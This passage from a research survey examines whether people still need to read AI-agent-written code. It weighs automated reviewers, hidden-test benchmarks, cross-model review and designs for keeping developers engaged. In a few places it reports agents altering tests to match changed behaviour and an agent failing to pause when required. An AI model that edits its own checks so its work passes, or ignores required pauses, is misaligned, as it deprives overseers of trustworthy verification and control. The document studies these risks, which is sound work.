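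An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, checks nearly every change. According to Osmani, engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, and the share of pull requests that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Anthropic also tested it on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of them. That is impressive because Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds. A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may also miss some of the same problems.

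Even a tool that found every bug would replace only part of what reviewers do. Osmani cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. In many of the others, reviewers shared context, taught colleagues or suggested better approaches. If an automated reviewer finds the bugs and people stop reading, the code may improve while fewer people know how it works.

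Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal, judged partly by whether another engineer could understand it and build on it. If they are right, cognitive debt would be easier to reduce, because engineers could learn how a part of the code works when they need to, though they would still have to spend time doing so.

### What is new about an old problem

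For decades, companies have run software that nobody fully understands. Storey cites a classic 1988 study in which no single developer understood all of a large system. In her view, a team needs enough shared understanding to change the system safely. Deslandes (2026), in *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo's CTO isn't worried*, describes Undo's usual work as finding expensive bugs in 30-year-old code written by engineers nobody can track down.

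Defects can also stay hidden for months in code that people wrote and carefully reviewed. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a bug behind Microsoft's November outage. A July fix introduced the bug, which stayed in production worldwide for more than three months until a certain kind of load made the servers lock up. Woodruff says that people had written and reviewed the software behind that month's outages the old way.

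The biggest difference from older systems is probably speed. Storey argues that cognitive debt isn't new, but can now build up much faster and is harder to detect. An old banking system became hard to understand over decades, as the people who knew it retired. A team using agents can reach the same point in a few weeks, while everyone who approved the code still works there and may believe they understand it. The old system has also been used for decades, during which customers found many of its bugs and programmers fixed them.

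Anthropic reports that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly fourteen times the 2025 weekly average. Agents didn't write all of these commits, and many are trivial, but the number of people available to understand them has not grown nearly as fast.

With older code, at least one person usually understood each part when they wrote it. A maintainer could ask that person, or a colleague who remembered the design discussions. With agent-written code, there may never have been such a person. In some ways an agent is a better source than a retired programmer, because it is always available and can read thousands of files. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

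An agent that didn't write the code, or no longer has the original session, has to infer the reasons behind the code from the code itself and any surviving records. It can tell a maintainer that deleting a customer also deletes their invoices, and point to the setting that causes it. But unless someone recorded the decision, it can only guess whether anyone intended the invoices to be deleted.

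## Whether a person still needs to read every line

Some experienced programmers now think that reading every line is the wrong goal. Most of them still want people in the process, but they want developers to read less code, choose more carefully what to read, and rely on other checks for the rest.

### The case against reading everything

Osmani used to advise developers to review every line an agent wrote, but in September 2026 he wrote that he would give that advice very differently. He still wants some review of every change and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it, but that person may rely on an agent's review or read only the sensitive parts. He argues that how soon a team can stop reading most of its code depends on how much effort it takes to check work that nobody read and to undo a failure that the checks missed.

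Careful reading is slow, as the earlier figures show, and many changes carry little risk. Meta uses a model called Diff Risk Score to predict which changes will cause a production incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one:

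(60% ÷ 10%) ÷ (40% ÷ 90%) = 13.5

Reviewers would find many more harmful changes per hour by carefully reading the flagged changes, but 40% of harmful changes would not be flagged.

Reading can also be a poor way to find a particular mistake. Willison wrote in August 2026 that looking over every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change". A developer could overlook the missing ownership check while reading the code but find it with a single test.

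Monperrus (2026) goes furthest, arguing in *The End of Code Review* that agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge within a team, more cheaply than people can. He thinks mandatory human review of agent-written code slows teams down and gives only the appearance of safety, because people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. He supports that last claim with a 2015 paper, which predates coding agents, but the experiments on silent defects described earlier support it better. His case for agents is weaker, because it relies partly on how well they fix bugs, which is a different skill from reviewing.

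Agents' reliability supports skipping one change more than it supports skipping many in a row. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On average, agents completed about 95% of requests that started from working code. If each of 20 requests succeeded independently at that rate, the chance that all of them succeeded would be:

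0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

When Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 20 requests in sequence, the agents completed every request without breaking an earlier test in only 39% of attempts.

### Why agents differ from compilers

Very few programmers read the processor instructions that a compiler produces from their source code. If people could stop reading those, perhaps they can stop reading the code that agents write too.

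Ferris and Bonilla take the precedent of compilers seriously. When FORTRAN began translating programs automatically in the 1950s, checking every machine instruction became less practical, so people developed other reasons to trust the result. Researchers published a proof that a simple compiler was correct in 1967, and a US government agency issued standard test programs in 1973. Later methods included checking each translation against its source and running random programs through several compilers to compare the results. Developing these checks took more than fifty years, so the history is a better argument for building new checks than for giving up line-by-line reading now.

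A compiler also has a much easier job, because its input already specifies exactly what should happen. Given `next_start < current_end`, it must produce instructions that make that comparison, and anything else is a bug. An agent asked to "add account deletion" has to decide whether to keep or delete the account's invoices, and either choice is consistent with the request.

Osmani instead emphasizes that an agent doesn't reliably give the same answer twice, so nobody can certify it as they certified older code generators. That matters, but even an agent that always gave the same answer would have to guess about the invoices. Ferris and Bonilla add that an agent may change its own tests, which a compiler never does.

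The most useful precedent may be checking each translation against its source, because nobody then has to trust the translator. Developers could check agents' work the same way if they had a precise statement of what the code should do.

### Specifications and independent tests

A specification states what the code should do. For a feature that deletes accounts, it might say that only the account's owner can delete it and that the company keeps invoices for seven years. This gives a reviewer, human or AI, something to compare the code with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a specification, a reviewing agent can only check the code "against itself".

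Specifications fail when nobody thinks of the requirement, as with the invoices. Writing down every detail would remove this problem but take nearly as much thought as programming. *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* (Eisele, 2026) sets the more realistic target of specifying enough that correctness can be checked.

Tests can check parts of a specification automatically, and they are much more useful when they come from someone other than the agent. Cuadron and Gupta turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 sequences of 20 requests. For each request, an agent started a new conversation with the code left by the previous request. The agent could write and run its own tests, but Cuadron and Gupta judged its success with hidden tests taken from the real developers' work.

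Agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a missed mistake. After a miss, the next request failed about twice as often. By the end of the sequence of requests, the code passed all the hidden tests in 51% of attempts.

Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. That raised the average from 51% to 59%. After an agent repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than usual. Agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a starting point as human code, with an average difference of about one percentage point. This supports Osmani's view, because an outside check improved the results without anyone reading the code.

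Even with the message, about four in ten sequences still ended with something broken, and the extra repairs sometimes broke working features. The hidden tests also came from developers who had already worked out what the code should do, and most teams don't have such tests for a new feature.

Tests are no longer an independent check on the code if the agent can edit them. In the June essay *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani advises reading test changes more carefully than code changes, because an agent may change what the software does and then alter the test to match. A developer who reads only 50 lines of a large diff could reasonably choose the test changes.

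### Review by another model

A reviewing model can look at every change without getting tired. Anthropic reports a low error rate for its reviewer's findings, but that rate counts false alarms, not missed defects, and a reviewer that raises few false alarms can still miss many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, yet it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. The best of the nine systems tested found about a third, though these systems used older models such as GPT-5.2.

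Newer models also miss many errors. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished code, half of which was wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, got better results with Claude's 5.5 models. They used 90 agent-written changes that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 of the changes were wrong by a stricter standard. At high effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%) and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. If one in six incoming changes were wrong, 83% would be correct before review, and 91% of those this reviewer accepted would be correct.

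That is a substantial improvement for about 12 cents a review, but many wrong changes would still get through. The true miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have checked for something the original request didn't require.

False alarms cause problems too, especially if an agent acts on them automatically. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two Claude models received GitHub Copilot's review comments on pull requests that had no defects. Both edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

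### AI reviewers compared with people

People and AI reviewers tend to comment on different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. More than 95% of the AI comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also asked why the code was written a certain way, discussed testing and explained things to colleagues. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI. Some of that gap could come from developers ignoring bots, so the AI suggestions they didn't adopt weren't necessarily bad.

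*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports a much larger gap for the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Three AI reviewers each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers raised. The AI reviewers mostly checked formatting and broken references, while people noticed missing or outdated rules. These files are not ordinary code, though, and the percentages don't count problems that the AI reviewers found but people missed.

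Neither study tested people and AI reviewers on the same code with known defects, and a team would need that comparison before replacing human reviewers with AI. People might not do well in it, since they fixed only 39% of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. An AI reviewer that catches about half of the wrong changes is therefore not obviously worse than a typical developer.

### When a model reviews its own code

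Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the author and reviewer were the same agent.

A second reviewer helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects independently, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), but if the second always misses what the first missed, together they still miss 40%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that models from the same family are closer to the second case because they share training data and blind spots. Even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites a study in which two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

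Song also tested this directly with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4, a model from another company, raised the share to 56.7%. However, this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a more independent one.

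Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) review each other's solutions to 116 programming puzzles. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but not run it. The table shows the share of solutions that were correct at the end:

| Who wrote the solution | No review | Claude reviewed | Codex reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
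| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Self-review can help, since Codex improved its own work considerably. But Codex made Claude's work worse when reviewing it, so using a different model as the reviewer doesn't always help. Having Claude review Codex's solutions worked no better than having Claude write the solutions itself.

Monperrus suggests requiring several different agents to agree before a change goes through. Some evidence suggests that different reviewers add coverage. *Agentic Code Review* describes an engineer who ran four review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the places flagged, 93.4% were each flagged by only one tool. This shows that the tools flag different places, but it doesn't show how many of their findings were real defects or how many defects all four missed.

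### Staged release and easy reversal

A team can also release a change to a few users first, watch for problems and withdraw it if any appear. This catches problems that neither tests nor reviewers anticipated, such as a page that crashes for customers with unusually long names. It works well for a new button or a redesigned page, because a mistake harms few people and withdrawing the change fixes it.

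Staged release only works if someone can see the failure. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) says, "You can't verify what you can't observe!" For example, the missing ownership check would cause no errors during a trial release unless a customer happened to abuse it.

Reverting the code also doesn't always undo what it did. If the deletion feature has erased a customer's invoices, restoring yesterday's version of the software won't bring them back. This is Osmani's second cost, and it could be high for this feature even though the code change is small.

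### A healthcare platform whose operator couldn't read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* gives the most detailed account of these substitutes working together. Ferris and Bonilla used two interviews and six months of project records to study the healthcare platform described earlier. The platform handled scheduling, payroll and support for note-taking, along with background functions such as access control and backups. Reading the code was unrealistic because the operator had no formal software training and couldn't have built the system herself or judged its code line by line.

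At the start of each session, the main agent reread a rulebook of lessons from earlier work. A separate agent, which hadn't seen the main agent's conversation, reviewed each change. None of the agents had access to production data. The operator approved each plan and tried the result before release, and she could also ask new agents to audit larger parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question without showing them each other's answers.

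The operator was skeptical of her own checks and said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, the project recreated the failure it was meant to catch. When someone confirmed a problem, an agent fixed it and looked for similar ones, and new tests and rules were added to guard against a repeat. Ferris and Bonilla later compared the project's checks with 84 items from established security guidance and found that they addressed 69 (82%). This suggests that she had covered most well-known kinds of problem, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure.

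The worst failures were in the checks themselves. Besides the monitors that never established whether a usable backup existed, one audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If ten checks should have run and two never started, it could show 100% after eight passes. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

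Reading every line probably wasn't the best way to prevent these failures. Someone could have found the backup problem by asking whether anyone had ever restored a backup. The operator needed to understand what each check had tested and what its result could prove, but she didn't need to know every line. Adding another reviewing agent gave her another check to understand.

The case can't show that this approach is as safe as having experts read the code, because it included no comparison. The operator helped create the process and may have judged it favorably. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code were all Claude models, so they may have missed the same things.

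### Which changes still need a reader

Even Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. *Agentic Code Review* considers how much damage a failure could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. Greiler's *SCOPE*, a model for deciding how closely to oversee each change, considers both the change's risk and the need for people to agree on it.

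Meta uses risk scores to decide which code changes can skip ordinary review. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if its score is in the lowest 5%. The limit is the lowest 20% for changes from AI tools and bots, and the lowest 50% for certain approved automated jobs. Many automated changes are probably routine, which may explain why the limit is stricter for people.

Developers are more cautious about some kinds of changes than others. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether, if a change had passed automated tests, they would accept it without asking for an explanation. They were reluctant to do so for security-sensitive code and complex features, whether a person or an AI had written them. AI authorship made the biggest difference to their answers for refactoring, which is supposed to leave the software's behavior unchanged.

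The hardest cases are changes that look routine but aren't. Monperrus also makes an exception for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The deletion feature could be one of these, since nobody told the agent to keep the invoices. But a team can apply this exception only if someone notices that a requirement is missing, which is unlikely if that person has read neither the plan nor the code.

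### Whether good outcomes are enough

Reviewers already seem to be commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the open-source AI projects it examined, the rate of human comments had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for those with no detectable AI use.

People may not need to read every line if the software keeps working. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined whether AI-written changes at one company needed more repair than other changes. Within a week, AI-written changes were followed by a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often. But they were also followed by a new feature 4.8 points more often, so the developers making them may just have been busier. This is mildly reassuring, although the study couldn't link fixes to the changes that caused the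 bugs. Like the counts of reverted changes, it also misses bugs that nobody has noticed.

Understanding can also come later. In *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, Goedecke points out that large companies often have code that no current employee knows. He has taken over abandoned systems and learned to work on them effectively. He acknowledges that this takes time, which is acceptable before a planned change but much less so during an outage.

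Other programmers think code is worth reviewing even when it works. Greiler argues in *From Peer Review to Self-Review* that when one developer checks an agent's work alone, the team can lose the shared understanding that came from colleagues reading each other's changes. A program can also become steadily harder to modify while passing every test. In *party of one for code review*, Beck, who works alone with an agent, still wants to know whether the code remains simple enough for both of them to change.

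Responsibility is also unsettled. In *the final bottleneck*, Ronacher compares software to weaving, where responsibility for bad cloth moved from the weaver to the factory, which simply replaced the cloth. He suspects software may go the same way but is uneasy about it. The comparison works for software that a company can replace or restore without much harm, where good outcomes are probably enough. It works less well for the deletion feature, because a customer may not look for a missing invoice until a tax audit years later.

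## Designs meant to keep developers reviewing and understanding

If developers are going to read less code, what they read and how closely they read it matter more. Researchers and toolmakers have suggested many designs that might help, but have tested only a few on people using coding agents. Much of the other evidence comes from studies of programming students, reviews of human-written code, or tasks that don't involve code.

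| When it acts | Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before coding | Ask the developer to make the main decisions | Small experiment with coding agents |
| Before coding | List rejected alternatives and open questions in the plan | Proposed |
| During coding | Pause when the agent departs from the plan | Proposed, and many developers want it |
| During coding | Limit the size of each batch | Observed among agent users, but no experiment |
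| After coding | Show the riskiest files first | Proposed (file order studied only in ordinary code review) |
| After coding | Compare the result with the approved decisions | Part of the same small experiment with coding agents |
| After coding | Link a walkthrough to the code | Proposed |
| Before accepting AI output | Make people stop and think | Tested on meal choices and writing tasks |
| Before using the code | Have people predict, explain or write part of it | Tested on students using chatbots |
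| Before merging | Ask questions about the change | Proposed (quizzes used so far only for research) |

### Before coding: asking for decisions

Before it writes any code, an agent could ask the developer questions such as "Should deleting a customer also delete their invoices?"

In Aporia, which Kasibatla and colleagues compared with Claude Code's planning, the developer types a goal, and an agent reads the code and generates yes-or-no questions, five at a time. Clicking a question shows arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, where developers can also add decisions the agent didn't raise. An agent writes tests for each decision, and coding starts when the developer clicks "Implement plan".

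With Aporia, the 14 programmers made about three times as many design decisions as with Claude Code. Nine said Aporia brought up things they hadn't thought of. Afterwards they described about the same number of rules with each tool, but based on the error rates reported earlier, each person got an average of about one rule wrong with Claude Code and half a rule wrong with Aporia. They also left out about 2.6 of the code's rules per person with Claude Code and 1.7 with Aporia, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

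Participants found the two tools about equally demanding. Everyone had 25 minutes per task, so the study can't show how much time the questions would add in ordinary work. Three people had trouble changing direction partway through. Many said they would use Aporia for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits.

Developers can still answer without thinking. One participant said, "I was just kind of clicking yes". Requiring written answers would make this harder, but pilot participants found that too much work. A more serious problem is that the agent may never ask the important question. A developer who has answered fifteen questions about account deletion might reasonably feel finished, even if none of them was about invoices.

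A simpler design would change only the format of the plan. The deletion plan could list options the agent rejected, such as hiding accounts for thirty days, and questions it hasn't settled, such as what happens to invoices. The list would take perhaps a minute to read. But the agent could fill it with trivial questions, and the developer could skip it. Nobody appears to have tested this format by itself.

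UCSB Library's *Planning*, a lesson on coding agents, suggests that developers ask whether the plan reveals gaps in their own understanding and whether it resolved ambiguities as they expected. Asking these questions requires no new software, but the lesson offers no evidence that they help. In its own demonstration, the lesson says that the revised plan "looks fine" and moves straight on to building.

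### During coding: pauses and smaller batches

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked for were more likely than others to want agents to pause when departing from the plan (59% versus 34%).

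The harness could provide this pause by comparing the agent's work with the plan and stopping the agent when they differ. Comparing file names, as Abdo and Brom's projects did, is easy but misses unapproved behavior inside an approved file. A second model could compare the code's behavior with the plan, though it would also make mistakes. The harness should also enforce the pause itself, since the agent in charge of those projects usually didn't stop when it was supposed to.

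Each pause delays the work, especially if the developer is away. If the only choices are "continue" and "stop", many people will probably press "continue". Asking for a decision would be better, such as "The payment company won't remove customers with unpaid bills. Should I keep the account or cancel the bill?" A developer could still pick at random, but would at least see what had changed.

A harness could also stop after a fixed amount of work. The experienced developers observed by Huang and colleagues already worked in small steps, and students who accepted changes file by file understood their code better. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who follow the agent's work, or read the code afterwards, to keep their "mental model of how the code works". But these people chose to work this way, and a developer who prefers large batches might not become more careful just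 because the tool delivers small ones.

Smaller batches also don't reduce the total reading. A 5,000-line change split into 200-line batches would still take about 12.5 hours to inspect, with 25 stops. A developer who accepts each batch unread has to click more and gains nothing. It probably makes more sense to divide the work by purpose than by length, so that the developer sees the deletion endpoint alone before the agent starts on the emails.

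### After coding: organizing what the developer reads

Common review tools list changed files alphabetically. *CG-Diff* (2026) cites research showing that reviewers pay more attention to files near the top. Reviewers quoted in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) complain that alphabetical order separates code from its tests and mixes important changes with trivial or automatically generated ones. In the deletion change, a tool could put the endpoint and its test first and the button's styling last.

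Listing the files an agent changed in order of risk would add almost no reading time, but a poor ranking could draw attention away from the file with the defect. Reviewers could also read the first file and approve the rest unread. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) found that no single order dominated in real reviews, and recommends showing the size of each file's change and letting reviewers rearrange the list. *CG-Diff* instead arranges the change by which functions call which. These studies are about ordinary code review, and nobody appears to have tested ordering agents' changes by risk.

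A tool could also show each approved decision beside the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Aporia did part of this by grouping its tests under the decisions they checked. Five of the 14 participants used the tests to choose what to try by hand, but 11 said they didn't always engage with them. Participants used the Decision Bank much more, and one reread it while waiting for the agent to finish. Kasibatla and colleagues conclude that developers working quickly will only use aids they can understand at a glance.

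Developers can easily put too much trust in a list of test results that is quick to scan. A green tick beside "only the owner can delete an account" might mean only that the test confirmed the owner can delete it. The developer would have to open the test to learn whether it also tried deleting the account as a different customer.

*Cognitive Tours* (2026) proposes walkthroughs that developers put together by hand. A tour covers the reasons for a feature, the decisions, the code, the evidence that it works and anything still uncertain. It can include rejected ideas, which rarely appear in the code. Writing a tour should help developers notice what they can't explain, but it takes time, and they could easily have the agent write it and skip the thinking.

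Automatic maps of the code require less work from the developer. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) presents a graph of the project that developers can inspect and modify while working with an agent. The graph is meant to preserve their understanding as the agent's changes accumulate. It may help them navigate the project, but it doesn't make them study the code, and large graphs can be hard to read.

### Why the agent's summary is a weak check

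An agent's summary is unlikely to mention mistakes the agent didn't notice, such as the missing ownership check. Asking the same agent to "check the code" has a similar weakness. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that the agent's review can look like verification without providing an independent judgment of where the code might fail.

The record of the agent's work is better evidence because it contains failed attempts and test results. Fan (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether such records help AI reviewers. The study used 339 agent-written solutions to 113 tasks, along with 882 comments that a good review should contain. Reviewers produced 4 to 7 percentage points more of those comments with the records, which were tested in four formats, than with the diff alone.

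Human reviewers might not benefit as much, because the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues usually just glanced at agents' logs. A tool could instead link each claim in the summary to the command or code that supports it. Checking a claim such as "all tests pass" would then take one click, though most people might still never check.

### Cognitive forcing

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people's quick judgments so they have to think before continuing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first. A permission prompt also interrupts people, but it doesn't require them to think about anything in particular.

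*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared showing an AI's suggestions immediately with holding them back, in a study of 199 people choosing healthier meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions, about a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either had to make their own choice first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

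| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those questions without the AI. Across all the questions, people did about equally well with and without forcing (57% versus 56%), perhaps because forcing also led them to reject a few more good suggestions. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The people who trusted the AI most, or most wanted to use it, tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a design's popularity is a poor measure of whether it works.

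The results may not carry over to programming, because a missing ownership check doesn't show on the screen the way a wrong ingredient shows in a photograph. A 30-second delay before each of the roughly forty actions in a typical session would also add 20 minutes, and developers could use that time to read email instead of reviewing the code.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI plans for writing tasks rather than coding. They divided 214 people into four groups. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The AI's work contained errors in three of the five tasks.

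People prompted to look for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those prompted to consider "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the prompt to look for assumptions was associated with lower odds of judging the work correctly than no prompt (odds ratio 0.45).

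Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt, but their results give little reason to think it works better than no prompt. People found the two prompts together most helpful for giving feedback, but using both didn't make them significantly more accurate. In separate interviews with 12 people, nobody thought having no prompt best supported critical thinking. Prompts can apparently make people feel they are thinking more critically without improving their judgments.

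Some people also resist being slowed down. *Drag or Traction* (2026) studied designers using AI to develop ideas. One designer, who had copied the AI's output word for word when nothing prevented it, rejected the added friction outright. The paper also describes "friction fatigue" and recommends telling users why they are being interrupted.

### Predicting, explaining and writing code

Programming teachers have long used more demanding exercises. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 82 students to one of seven exercises or to a baseline group that received only AI-written code and an explanation. The students practiced on four tasks, then solved two similar ones without AI.

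The most promising exercise initially hid the AI's code and revealed another line each time students correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what the program should do next. These students averaged 58% on the later tasks, versus 32% for the baseline group. Students who predicted variable values or put scrambled lines in order averaged 54%. None of these gains was statistically significant. The groups had only 10 or 11 students, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 153 participants in total.

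Students averaged about 15 minutes with the hidden-code exercise and 18 with the scrambled lines, compared with about 10 at baseline. Students who had to find and fix planted errors reported more frustration (73 versus 47 on average), although this difference would not pass the study's stricter threshold for multiple comparisons.

Students could finish most of these exercises without thinking hard about the code. In one, a model scored students' explanations of part of the code, but the correct answer appeared after three attempts. Another had them type over the code, which they could do without understanding it. In several of the exercises, students also ran the finished code less often than the baseline group. They may have tested it already, but a forced exercise could also replace checks that people would otherwise do themselves.

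A coding agent could use a similar exercise for only the riskiest part of a change. Before showing the deletion endpoint, it might ask, "What should happen if a customer sends another customer's account number?" A developer who answers "the server should refuse" can then look for that check in the code. Someone in a hurry could type "return an error" without learning anything, or paste the question into another chatbot. This is only a proposal, and the exercise wouldn't cover the invoices unless the agent also asked about them.

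Tools could also quiz developers before merging to check that they understand the finished change. Balepur and colleagues showed that a model can write such questions about a particular person's code. Two students who answered 12 questions without seeing the code got 38% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Balepur and colleagues suggest repeating quizzes after every few projects, but nobody appears to have tested them as a condition for merging.

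*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a comprehension experiment, shows how a quiz could make people read code beforehand. Participants had two to three minutes to answer four questions about each piece of code. They could see the code during the quiz, but the short time limit discouraged them from waiting until then to read it. For a developer who merges ten changes a day, similar quizzes would take 20 to 30 minutes a day, plus the reading. An unsupervised developer could also ask an agent for the answers.

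The most direct option is to have developers write some of the code. *Flowcode* (2026), a tool for teaching creative programming, leaves blanks in the code it generates and has no copy button. One user said this was "forcing us to learn instead of just copy-paste". *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes a student who rewrote AI-generated code to understand it before using it. Both examples are users' own accounts rather than measured gains.

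In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. Three participants interviewed by Oertel and colleagues were certain that no amount of effort could make them understand generated code, especially complex code, as well as code they had written themselves. If they are right, better review tools can only partly replace writing code as a way to understand it.

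### Teaching settings in current tools

Anthropic added two teaching settings to Claude Code in 2025. The Explanatory setting adds short notes on the code and the reasons for it while the agent works. The Learning setting also leaves small pieces of code for the developer to write, marked `TODO(human)`. OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT the same year, but not for Codex.

Learning probably improves understanding more than notes do, because developers can easily ignore notes. But it takes more time, and developers can have another agent write the piece it leaves for them. No published experiment appears to have tested either setting with professional developers. Both are optional, so they probably attract people who already want to learn.

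### When to interrupt

Using all these designs together would probably make developers pay less attention. They would face questions before the work, pauses during it and a quiz afterwards, and would soon learn to get through them as quickly as possible. Asking less often may not be enough to prevent this, because Yan found that people who saw fewer prompts still approved many actions they should have refused.

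Interruptions make the most sense where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. For the deletion feature, the tool could ask about the invoices before coding, and the developer could review the endpoint closely before release. The tool wouldn't need to ask about the color of the button. Risk rules based only on file names would miss some cases, since a one-line change to an ordinary file can erase customer data.

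People seem to become more alert after a visible failure, but possibly only until the next success. If reminders work the same way, the effect of one shown at the start of a session would wear off long before the developer sees the diff. A reminder would be more useful where the developer decides whether to accept the diff, especially if it included something specific to check, such as "No test tries to delete another customer's account."

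Dissanayake and colleagues similarly suggest that tools should explain what passing checks establish and point out untested requirements. They propose doing this after failures, at important handoffs, or when the existing tests cover little, but they didn't test this. Developers would quickly start dismissing the warnings if a tool flagged every untested detail.

A good time to question developers may be while the agent is working. A developer who is waiting anyway could predict how the endpoint should behave without delaying the feature. But many developers use that time for other work or to run more agents, so they may not welcome a question.

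### What the approval button makes easy

A developer can approve a plan with one keypress, but reading it may take several minutes. In most tools, approval also starts the work, so developers can't use it only to say that the approach sounds reasonable.

Tools could separate these decisions by having one button to approve the approach and another to start the coding after the developer has settled the open questions. This would add a click, which could soon become automatic. OpenCode, the agent in the UCSB lesson, already requires developers to leave plan mode and then type an instruction to start building. In the lesson, that instruction is "The plan looks good. Go ahead!"

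Making inspection easier would probably help more. The approval screen could open on the invoice question with no answer selected, or show the endpoint's code so the developer doesn't have to search for it. No published experiment appears to have compared such defaults in coding agents.

Half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A tool could let developers record this when they merge, so their teammates know which code nobody has studied. But developers might not admit it if their manager could see the record.

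### Measuring understanding

Companies often judge coding agents by how much work they finish. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study by Sarkar in which organizations using Cursor's agent merged 26% more changes. This may be a gain in productivity, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood the changes. A team could also merge more changes by reviewing them less.

Passing tests doesn't show that a developer understands the code. In Qiao and colleagues' Copilot experiment on the 3,818-line project, one student passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. The student said Copilot had reduced the task to copying and pasting the first solution it gave.

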